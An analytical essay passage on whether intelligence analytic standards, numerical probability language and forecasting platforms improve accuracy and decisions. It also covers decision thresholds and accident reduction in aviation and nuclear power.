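Manger and van der Weide (2025) tested the link between analytical rigor and accuracy in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*. They used reports that junior analysts in the Dutch armed forces had written during a four-week training course. The trainees worked on real security questions, using only public sources. Of the 248 reports in the archive, 105 contained a forecast that the researchers could check. Most of the rest described a situation without predicting anything.

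Two raters scored the reports for rigour from 0 to 21, using seven of the nine standards and leaving out consistency and visuals. They also removed the correctness of the judgment from the accuracy standard, because including it would have made the comparison circular. After practising on 15 reports and refining their instructions, they agreed closely on another ten, then divided the rest between them. This suggests that single raters can be more reliable than those in *Better Together* if they practise for longer.

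The average report scored only 8.2 for rigour. The researchers searched news archives to check whether each predicted event had happened. They also converted the trainees' probability words into numbers to calculate Brier scores, which averaged 0.185.

More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores. The rank correlation was −0.36, which is negative because lower Brier scores are better. Squaring it gives 0.13, so rigour accounted for about an eighth of the variation in how the reports ranked on accuracy. The link looked stronger when the researchers counted only whether each forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, leaving out the 25 that were at 50 percent. If one successful and one failed forecast were drawn at random, the successful one would come from the more rigorous report about three times in four. But roughly a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports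 with poor rigour.

The forecasts of 50 percent were uninformative. The events they described happened only 28 percent of the time, and the reports containing them were less rigorous than those with successful forecasts. Some trainees seem to have written "even chance" because they had not worked out the answer.

Four of the seven standards had no detectable link with Brier scores: sourcing, separating fact from assumption, alternatives and relevance. But Congress had asked for the first three after the intelligence failure over Iraq. The link with accuracy came from the other three standards, which cover how well a report explains its uncertainty, argues its case and identifies the factors that will decide the outcome.

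An agency shouldn't drop the four standards on this evidence. Nearly all the trainees scored badly on sourcing, and a real link is hard to detect when scores differ so little. Relevance was hard to judge because the trainees wrote for imaginary customers. Scores for considering alternatives varied widely, so that result is harder to explain away, but considering alternatives may still help a government prepare for surprises.

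### Why the Dutch result does not show that standards work

The most likely alternative explanation is ability, since a clever or hard-working trainee will probably both write a better report and make a better forecast. If so, requiring a weaker trainee to add a paragraph on uncertainty would raise the rigour score without making the forecast more accurate. All the trainees took the same course, so the study had no comparison group that worked without standards.

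The raters may also have known how the events turned out, because they scored the reports after the forecasts' deadlines had passed and some of the events may have been in the news. An argument looks more convincing to someone who knows its conclusion was right. The evidence gives less support to the possibility that easy questions produced both better reports and better forecasts. Forecasts on easy questions were more accurate, but the reports on them were no more rigorous.

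Even if rigour improves accuracy when analysts pursue it for its own sake, the effect might disappear once their grades depend on it. An analyst can satisfy the standard on alternatives by inventing a weak rival explanation and then rejecting it. Tetlock and Mellers described the agencies' belief that following such standards produces accuracy as "a massive institutional bet". Mandel and Tetlock suggest that some accepted practices could be making reports worse. Manger and van der Weide cite research in which forecasters adapted better when they had to answer for their results rather than their methods.

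An agency could test this fairly cheaply. It could collect a few hundred draft reports and ask each author for a probability. A random half of the authors would revise their drafts to meet the standards, while the others spent the same time revising however they liked. Everyone would then give a second probability, and once the outcomes were known, the agency would compare how much each group's probabilities had improved. Nobody seems to have run such a trial.

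### The official record

Officials say the standards are working. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of the directive, said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed that "we're getting better". Bishop writes that the use of the standards has steadily improved rigour, as measured by ODNI's and the agencies' own graders. But the only source he cites is an article from 2011, which can't cover the following 13 years.

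Higher ratings could mean that analysts reason better, that they have learned what graders look for, or that graders have become more lenient. Averaging thousands of ratings removes much of the random disagreement between graders, but it doesn't correct for a gradual change in how strict they all are. ODNI could check for this by having current graders assess some old reports, with the dates removed, alongside new ones.

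The intelligence scholar John Gentry is the best-known sceptic. He argues that analysts were already following most of these principles before 2004, and that the directive mainly added procedures. He thinks it has helped new and weak analysts a little, but gives experienced ones no real guidance. Manger and van der Weide point out that he has no meaningful data for this either. The officials Gentry interviewed generally liked the standards, especially the younger ones.

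The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Bishop also says the standards improve weak work more than strong work. A checklist could plausibly have this effect, and it would still be useful because a bad report can do a lot of damage. But the Dutch trainees are the kind of analysts Gentry expects the standards to help, so even a proper trial on trainees would not show whether the standards help experienced analysts.

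Agencies have also applied the directive unevenly. The US Defense Department's inspector general examined the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and US Cyber Command in *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023). All four had programmes for applying the standards, and the three centres were grading their reports as required. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, newly hired analysts at all four received no training in the standards. Cyber Command, which was not required to grade its reports, had stopped grading them in March 2020 and had not resumed.

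Some of these gaps predated the pandemic. In 2018 the inspector general had recommended compulsory training for new analysts that covered the directive, and nearly five years later the department's policy was still a draft. DoD OIG also recommended training the senior analysts and editors who review junior analysts' work. A separate inspector general examined the standards at the Defense Intelligence Agency, but the public notice of DIA OIG's *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2023) gives only the review's purpose and the number of recommendations, which was one.

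The Defense Department's inspectors checked training and procedures, not the accuracy of reports, so these findings don't show that the standards fail. They do make it harder to credit the directive with improvements in places where analysts had never learned it. An agency could study the effect of the missed training by comparing forecasts by analysts hired just before the pandemic with forecasts by those hired during it, though remote work and other disruption would complicate the comparison.

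### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

The directive's standard on uncertainty addresses an old problem. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Joint Chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30 percent, but told Kennedy in their report that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, which failed within days.

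Gray came to believe that his wording had made the mistake possible, and it still troubled him in 1977. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30 percent", since he had other reasons to go ahead. But the Joint Chiefs were fairly pessimistic, and the phrase they chose made them sound optimistic.

A vague phrase can also hide disagreement. In 2011 the CIA told President Barack Obama that there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier version of the same research, describes how Obama pressed officials to be more explicit. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60 percent, and another CIA official said 95 percent. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the error over Iraq had made him warier of circumstantial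 evidence, while many counterterrorism officials had grown confident in their ability to find targets. The original phrase had concealed this difference, which was useful for the president to know. Obama, however, wondered whether the numbers disguised the uncertainty.

### Official scales

Governments have tried to solve the problem by giving each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. American analysts must use one of two sets of terms with the same ranges, so "likely" in one set means the same as "probable" in the other. Britain has a similar scale called the probability yardstick. The Dutch armed forces also have one, which Manger and van der Weide present.

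| United States | Britain | Dutch armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Remote: under 5% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: 5–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
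| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: 90–95% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Confirmed: over 95% |

The United States and the Netherlands are allies and share intelligence, but the same word can mean different things in their reports. American analysts call an 85 percent chance "very likely" and a 15 percent chance "very unlikely", while Dutch analysts call them "likely" and "unlikely".

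Analysts also confuse probability with confidence, which is how sound they think the basis for a judgment is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. To avoid confusing readers, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. But analysts often give only the confidence level. The 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a seven-step probability scale, but its key judgments used none of the scale's terms. They gave "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" instead, so readers had to guess how probable the agencies thought the judgments were.

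### What words cost in accuracy

Some officials defend using words instead of numbers because they say numbers would be falsely precise. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, wrote that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, a veteran of the American agencies, asked how a 6-in-10 chance really differs from a 7-in-10 chance.

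Friedman and colleagues answered this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose participants had given exact percentages. They rounded each percentage to the midpoint of the range for the corresponding word and recalculated the Brier scores. For example, a 70 percent forecast is "likely" on the American scale, so it became 67.5 percent. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.09 to about 0.106. If forecasters' fine distinctions were noise, rounding should have made no difference on average.

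The 2015 version used 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. Rounding to the American scale made forecasts less accurate on 72 percent of the questions. The published version of 2018 used 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions. It compared the American scale with two vaguer ways of expressing probability: giving only low, medium or high confidence, and writing "we judge" or "we assess", which means only that something is more likely than not. The figures below are the average increases in error.

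| Forecasters | American seven-step scale | Three confidence levels | "We judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 percent | 12 percent | 31 percent |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5 percent | 6 percent | 15 percent |
| Trained people in groups | 0.8 percent | 18 percent | 49 percent |
| Superforecasters | 6 percent | 236 percent | 562 percent |

The figures for superforecasters look more dramatic than they are because their errors were often close to zero, so even a small increase could be a large percentage. On half of their questions, the loss on the American scale was less than 2 percent. Still, it is clear enough that better forecasters lost more information when they had to speak vaguely.

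For ordinary forecasters, using the American scale reduced accuracy very little. The loss was consistent, as the researchers stress, but an average increase in error of 0.7 percent would rarely change a decision. Most of the lost accuracy came from using confidence levels and "we judge", so an agency that made its analysts use the official terms would avoid nearly all of it. In the 2015 version, the narrow ranges at the ends of the scale even improved many forecasts by making overconfident ones less extreme.

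All the participants gave their forecasts as numbers, so the study can't show whether thinking in words would have changed them. The events were about 11 weeks away on average, but real analysts often look much further ahead or judge present facts, such as whether a country has a weapons programme.

More importantly, the calculation assumed that readers know what range each word covers. Kennedy didn't, and neither did the experienced analysts who read the reports in Stastny and Lehner's study. Readers may not use a table of definitions even if it is printed at the front of a report. Numbers therefore probably help mainly because readers understand them, a benefit the rounding study did not measure. Putting the number next to the word, as the Canadian analysts did in their drafts, would take only a few seconds.

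The official scales are least suitable for rare disasters. "Almost no chance" covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 20 chance, and the American scale has no term for chances below 1 percent. If a disaster would kill 10,000 people, a 1 in 20 chance means 500 expected deaths and a 1 in 100 chance means 100. Rounding a true 1 percent risk to 3 percent, the middle of the range, adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, so the rounding study could not have shown how much such errors matter. For these risks, analysts should write a number, such as 1 in 200, even if their agency uses words for everything else.

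## Whether decision-makers use better judgments

Even an accurate forecast stated in plain numbers can't prevent a catastrophe unless somebody acts on it. Researchers call decision-makers' use of a judgment its uptake. Uptake was low for the American intelligence agencies' classified prediction market, even though Stastny and Lehner found that its forecasts were more accurate than the agencies' written reports.

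IARPA and the office that oversees analytic standards launched the prediction market on the intelligence agencies' secure network in 2010, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). People traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. By early 2018, about 4,300 people had made some 190,000 forecasts. Yet one interviewee in the paper estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total, or about twice a year.

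That figure is one interviewee's guess, and it probably understates how much analysts used the market. An analyst could check a price before writing and never mention it, and the interviewee said that the rules for documenting sources made the market awkward to cite. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be at most 20 reports a year, from agencies that produce thousands.

The market also lacked a permanent operator. The National Intelligence Council ran it for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. Its funding ran out in 2020. The agencies made little more use of the Good Judgment Project's methods. They circulated its training course, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from its polls into a finished report.

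### Why so few people used the market

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and sorted their answers under five possible obstacles.

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60 percent | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
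| Lack of interest | 56 percent | Decision-makers can't act on a probability |
| Ignorance of the tools' accuracy | 48 percent | Analysts and officials don't know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8 percent | Busy analysts have no time to learn a new system |
| Lack of transparency | 8 percent | People distrust a method they don't know |

With 25 interviewees, the top three percentages represent 15, 14 and 12 people, so their order means little. The gap between them and the last two, at two people each, is more informative. The researchers mainly asked how to make sure that new forecasting projects outlast the research stage, not why the market had failed, so an interviewee who recommended better publicity didn't necessarily think the market failed because too few people knew about it. They also found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own contacts, and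 every interviewee knew about the market, so the sample leaves out analysts who had never heard of it.

The interviews are most useful for explaining why people resisted or ignored the market. One interviewee said that numerical forecasts could "create a system of accountability", which would alarm middle managers because it would record their mistakes. Another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior analyst's. An analyst who had ignored the market said he thought it was a pastime for bored colleagues without a real job. Better publicity about the market's accuracy might have persuaded him, but it would also have made the middle managers more worried.

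Decision-makers' lack of interest is harder to fix. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20 or 40 percent chance of happening. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" by choosing questions they could measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for a new forecasting programme, similarly criticises IARPA's tournaments for favouring questions that were easy to write and settle over ones that mattered to policy. As a result, the tournaments produced good evidence about accuracy, but few officials needed the forecasts.

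Most of the interviewees who raised lack of interest thought that a few senior champions could overcome it. For example, if the president's daily briefing included a crowd forecast, other offices would want their own forecasts included. This is plausible, but a programme that depends on one champion may end when that person changes jobs.

Sixty percent of the interviewees would also require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality, which is a reasonable concern because analysts may already treat structured techniques that way. Still, analysts would at least have to look at the crowd forecast to explain why they disagree with it.

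### Cosmic Bazaar and its successors

In April 2020 the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials, with questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to make forecasts. Within a year the tournament had 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) presents it as an example for the United States, mainly because so many people took part. But the number of forecasters doesn't show whether any minister used a forecast, and the American market had also attracted thousands of people.

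Cosmic Bazaar was still running joint questions with an American platform that were due to close in January 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*. Cosmic Bazaar has since ended, Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies, militaries*, citing an interview with Adam Siegel. Siegel runs Cultivate Labs, which wrote software for the American agencies' trial of a prediction market. Some of the British work may resume at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London.

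The American platform, INFER, has closed too. It opened to the public in February 2022, and Ciocca and colleagues expected two more sites, for federal officials and the intelligence agencies, to open later that year. The research organisation RAND later took over INFER and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The platform collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. Its public archive preserves the questions and the accuracy rankings, which don't show whether any official acted on a forecast.

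National security experts interviewed for Ciocca and colleagues' paper gave, on average, a 74 percent chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The government could still adopt one in that time, but the main public attempt has already ended.

Other governments have continued forecasting on a smaller scale. The Swedish Defence Research Agency launched a public platform called Glimt in 2025 to help Ukraine (Slashdot, *Sweden's Crowd-Forecasting Platform 'Glimt' Helps Ukraine Make Wartime Predictions*). Siegel told Ingber that Ukrainian officials supply questions and that Kyiv uses the forecasts in some of its analysis of public sources. In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a think tank, runs a platform that supports European governments. It first holds workshops where officials discuss a broad problem, such as NATO's future on its eastern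 flank, and choose signs to watch for. Some of these signs become forecasting questions.

Both platforms start with a question that an official wants answered, which should make their forecasts more useful than those from a tournament. The evidence that anyone uses the forecasts comes mainly from Siegel, who sells forecasting software, so it needs independent confirmation.

Officials can also check public betting markets, where traders risk real money. These cost a government nothing, but Mark Kimmitt, a retired American general, warned in The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* that people who stand to make money from an event may try to bring it about. The classified market avoided this problem by using points. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market of its own in 2003 but dropped it amid controversy over betting on national security.

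Forecasting has a poor record of improving decisions. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that useful forecasting should have produced visible results by now, and that very few forecasts have led to demonstrably better decisions. In a related discussion, *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, a commenter replies that British ministerial teams, American officials and safety teams at AI companies have all used forecasting to inform decisions. Both claims could be true, because an official may find a forecast informative and still do what they had already planned.

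### When decision-makers don't want to know

The political scientist Richard Betts gave a more pessimistic explanation in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the most important mistakes came most often from decision-makers, occasionally from analysts, and seldom from the people who collected information. In his view, leaders interpret reports in the light of policies they have already chosen, and they are too busy to reconsider. If Betts is right, reforming intelligence agencies can help only a little.

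The clearest support for his view in the Iraq war case is an email about Curveball, the informant who invented Iraq's mobile weapons plants. The CIA had reasons to doubt him well before the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that by early 2001 German intelligence was saying that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. He had also described vehicles entering and leaving a depot at a spot where surveillance images showed a wall. Later, a German official told the CIA that he was crazy and not worth meeting.

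The only American intelligence official who had met Curveball raised similar concerns. In an email quoted by The Generation, a superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what Curveball had said, and that the "Powers That Be" probably didn't much care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. Peters's *Oh, that email* dates the reply to 4 February 2003, the day before Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations.

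The email shows what one CIA official believed about the government, which is weaker evidence than a record of what the president or his advisers thought. The official was wrong about at least one senior reader, Powell, who was trying to remove weak material from his speech. So the email only partly supports Betts. Policymakers may have made clear that they had already decided, but the CIA official then discouraged a warning that Powell would have wanted. A reporting line that bypassed the official might have helped that warning reach Powell, even if nothing could have stopped the war.

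There is more dispute about whether political pressure also changed the analysis. The WMD Commission concluded that it had not, but Peters reports that the commission's co-chairman, Laurence Silberman, was "mystified" when a journalist asked him about the email. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a foreign policy think tank, raised a stronger objection. It argued that if bad management and poor methods caused the errors, the same managers and methods should have caused them earlier, yet the estimates from 1998 to 2001 were more cautious and more accurate. It also quotes an analyst who said that the Department of Energy "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

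The timing doesn't prove that politics caused the change, because some of the evidence was new. The agencies only learned of the aluminium tubes in 2001, for instance. But the Carnegie Endowment was right that a commission that apparently never questioned the president or vice-president could not rule out politics.

Hindsight also weakens Betts's argument. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find someone who warned of it, which makes the people who ignored the warning look foolish. Whether they were foolish depends on how many similar warnings had turned out to be false. An official who receives 50 warnings of a coup in a year when one coup happens can't treat every warning as real, and would benefit greatly from analysts who could better tell real warnings from false ones.

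Defenders of better analysis can also reply that clear judgments make misuse easier to detect. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees favoured compulsory crowd forecasts partly because they would make it harder for people to politicise or cherry-pick analysis as it moved up the chain of command. If an estimate gives a 60 percent chance that a country has a weapon and a minister tells the public there is no doubt, anyone with both texts can see the exaggeration. If the estimate had read "we judge that the country has a weapon", the minister could claim to have summarised it fairly.

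Readers could not see where the public version of the Iraq estimate had dropped "we judge" until after the invasion, because the government kept the classified text secret. Clear wording then helped to establish who had exaggerated, and perhaps made officials more careful the next time, but it did nothing to stop the decision to invade. To prevent misuse, someone who can object, such as a legislative committee, has to see the original before the decision is final.

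### Experiments on uptake

Case histories can't show what officials would have done without the information they received. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs in response. They also cared about the quality of the evidence, valuing larger studies more.

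In the other experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more taxpayers to pay. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The result shows that good information can change what a government does, which none of the forecasting platforms has shown. However, the researchers had to inform about ten mayors for each additional municipality that adopted the policy. Conditions were also nearly ideal, because the letters were cheap and raised money, and a mayor could simply order them. Warning an official to delay a popular project would probably change policy less often.

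Even governments that run their own experiments often don't act on the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities. Each trial tested a small change to a message the city sent, such as clearer wording in a letter. The cities had agreed to the trials and had the results, yet they adopted a tested change in only 27 percent of cases.

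The strength of the evidence from a trial did little to predict whether a city adopted the change it had tested. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Cities kept changes to existing messages about two thirds of the time, but adopted entirely new messages only about one time in eight. The pattern also held for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so the expense of new letters doesn't explain it. The most likely reason is inertia. A city that sends a bill every year will keep using the improved version, while someone has to remember a new letter and arrange to send it.

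The researchers didn't assign cities at random to existing or new messages, so other differences between the trials may have contributed. Still, the finding fits the history of the prediction market, a new system that analysts had to visit in addition to their usual work. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends building forecasting into methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. This looks more promising than another separate website, though those methods may themselves do little to improve accuracy.

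The form of a judgment also affects how people respond to it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the risks stated in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Critics of numerical estimates had feared the opposite, that false precision would make leaders reckless.

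This suggests that writing "30 percent" instead of "a fair chance" might have made Kennedy more hesitant about the Bay of Pigs. But the professionals made hypothetical choices, with no allies to satisfy or plans already under way. More caution also isn't always better, since waiting for information can be more dangerous than acting. The researchers also found that when people had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating. An agency that switches to numbers should therefore train its forecasters too.

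### Conditions for uptake

These cases suggest that officials are more likely to use a forecast if a named person is responsible for delivering it, it concerns a choice they are about to make, it arrives in time, and they have agreed beforehand what they will do with it. Nobody has tested the four conditions together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The classified market shows why a platform needs someone responsible for it. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee told Samotin and colleagues. Asked where a future platform should go, ten interviewees named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight named the National Intelligence Council, which had already given up the market once. The Office of the Director looks like a less safe choice than it did in 2022. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg,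 2026) describes a decline in its effectiveness, rigour and political neutrality. Having an owner also doesn't guarantee that a platform will survive. Cosmic Bazaar closed even though it was run by the British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office in charge of analytic methods.

A forecast is relevant to a choice only if some possible answer would change it. Suppose a health ministry can buy a vaccine stockpile for £30 million, and the stockpile would prevent £100 million of harm in an outbreak. If the ministry wants the lowest expected cost, it should buy when

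p > C / H

where p is the probability of an outbreak, C is the cost of acting and H is the harm that acting would prevent. Here the threshold is 30 percent. A forecast of 20 percent means the ministry should save its money, and a forecast of 40 percent means it should buy. The interviewee who thought this difference rarely matters would be wrong about this decision.

If an outbreak would instead do £1 billion of preventable harm, the threshold falls to 3 percent. The ministry should then buy whether the forecast is 20 or 40 percent, and the interviewee would be right. It needs a forecast precise enough to distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent. Many decisions about catastrophes have similarly low thresholds, because the possible harm is so large compared with the cost of a precaution. Organisers who work out the threshold first will know which question to ask and how precise the answer must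 be. If no plausible forecast would cross the threshold, they don't need to ask.

Timing gets less attention than accuracy, but a forecast that arrives too late can't affect the decision. The Curveball email was written the day before Powell's speech, too late to check the informant's story properly. Some officials Ciocca and colleagues consulted wanted forecasts on a fixed schedule so they would know when to expect them. For a single large decision, it would be better to set the forecast's due date by working backwards from when money or reputations are committed, which is often well before formal approval.

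Agreeing on a rule beforehand is the least tested of the four conditions, although some AI developers now set such rules for their models. In the vaccine example, the ministry would record in January that it will buy the stockpile if the March forecast exceeds 30 percent. An official who then declines to buy at 40 percent would have to explain why in writing. Ministers still choose the threshold and can override it, but the rule makes it much harder to accept only the forecasts that support their plans.

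A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to manipulate the forecast. A forecaster who opposes the stockpile and believes the chance is 32 percent might report 28 percent. Combining many independent forecasts and scoring each forecaster over time would make this harder. The ministry could also wait to tell forecasters the threshold until they have answered.

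## Whether decision procedures have reduced accidents in dangerous industries

Officials can act on good advice without preventing harm, because the action may not work or the danger may have been receding anyway. The best evidence on whether such action reduces harm comes from airlines, nuclear power stations, oil platforms and hospitals, all of which have changed how they make safety decisions and have counted accidents or near misses for years. Their procedures are mostly ways of noticing trouble early, estimating how bad it could get and making somebody deal with it, so they have little in common with forecasting tournaments.

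### Commercial aviation

In 1997 two American commissions recommended cutting the aviation accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. The government and the industry set up joint teams to attempt this, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The team responsible for airlines became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* describes an earlier group that Boeing, the pilots' union and the airlines' trade association founded in January 1997 to coordinate their safety work.

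Members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team study past accidents, rank the causes by risk and agree on remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. They measure risk by the share of people on board who die, so an accident that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25 of a full planeload. The team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft, which together come to 13.9 full planeloads. Members divide that total by cause to see where a remedy could save the most lives.

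Airline employees also report their own errors voluntarily, and airlines pool safety data with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airlines must then show that they have considered the risks this information reveals. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, an inspector may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. The FAA also reports the team's best-known result, an 83 percent fall in the fatality risk of American commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008.

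That figure depends heavily on the starting point. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists one death in 1998 and three in 2008, so the FAA must have averaged over a longer period to find any fall. Adding up the deaths in three-year blocks gives very different results.

| Years | Deaths on US air carriers |
|---|---|
| 1994–96 | 787 |
| 1997–99 | 21 |
| 2006–08 | 54 |

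Deaths fell by 93 percent if measured from the mid-1990s, but more than doubled if measured from the late 1990s. Deaths are a cruder measure than the team's measure, planeloads, because one crash of a large jet can dominate a decade, but the team's measure also rests on few accidents. Longer periods are more reliable. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, reports official figures of 71 fatal accidents on American airlines from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017. Flying did become much safer, but these figures don't establish the cause.

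Flying had been getting safer for decades before the team existed. Worldwide figures from the Flight Safety Foundation show that the improvement has been steady.

| Years | Chance of a passenger dying on a flight |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |

*Steady Improvement* (Werfelman 2024) reports that the worldwide risk has roughly halved every ten years. American risk fell by 83 percent, to 17 percent of its old level. If it would have fallen to 50 percent anyway, it ended up about two thirds below the trend, which would be a large success for the team. This estimate is crude, because it applies a worldwide trend to one country and because earlier safety procedures presumably helped to produce that trend.

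Better equipment explains part of the fall. Crews used to fly sound aircraft into hillsides they couldn't see, until manufacturers developed a system that warns them of ground ahead. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever crashed this way. But airlines still had to decide to install it, and the safety team was among those pressing them to do so. In a document on lessons from aviation published by NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator, the FAA credits the 83 percent fall to the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

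### Nuclear power

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear engineers to learn much by counting them, so they calculate the risk from failures that happen more often. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident down into the events that would have to occur together, which engineers draw as a fault tree. Here is a small one with invented numbers.

- **Core damage** (needs all three)
  - The electricity grid fails: 0.04 a year, or once in 25 years
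  - Both emergency diesel generators fail (in either of two ways)
    - Each breaks down separately: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004
    - One shared fault disables both: 0.001
  - The steam-driven backup pump fails: 0.1

Where the tree needs all the events, engineers multiply the probabilities. Where any one event is enough, they add them, which is close to correct when the numbers are small. The chance that both generators fail is therefore 0.0014, and the frequency of core damage is

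0.04 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.0000056 a year

or about once in 180,000 years. An engineer who forgot the shared fault would get once in 625,000 years.

The calculation can also change what a plant's owner buys. A third generator with the same shared fault would improve the result only to about once in 250,000 years. Removing the fault, perhaps by correcting a maintenance manual, would improve it to once in 625,000 years.

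Analysts can use the same tree to calculate how likely a near miss was to become an accident. Suppose the grid fails while one generator is out of service for repair. The other generator starts and nobody is hurt, but the chance of core damage that day was 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored real events this way since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the method. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using risk assessment more widely in regulation.

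According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), nuclear plants sent the NRC 165 event reports in 2024. NRC analysts examined 24 of them closely and counted ten precursors for the year, meaning events with at least a roughly one-in-a-million chance of core damage. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten years since the programme began.

The rate neither rose nor fell significantly within that decade. Failures of emergency generators are a worrying exception to the good long-term record. They caused 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the previous high from 1990–92. Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65 percent of the risk, so a regulator who watched only the count could miss most of the danger.

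The lack of a rising trend doesn't justify Hunter's conclusion that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. With about seven precursors a year, a moderate rise could easily go unnoticed, and even a truly flat trend wouldn't show that risk management and oversight were the cause. The longer decline also has several other possible causes. After Three Mile Island, the industry improved its training and began inspecting its own plants. The United States also has fewer reactors than it did in 1990, and unplanned shutdowns are so expensive that owners have a strong reason to maintain their equipment.

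Plant owners' estimates of core damage frequency also fell during the 1990s and 2000s. This is weaker evidence than the precursor counts, because an estimate falls not only when engineers replace a bad pump but also when they make its assumptions less cautious.

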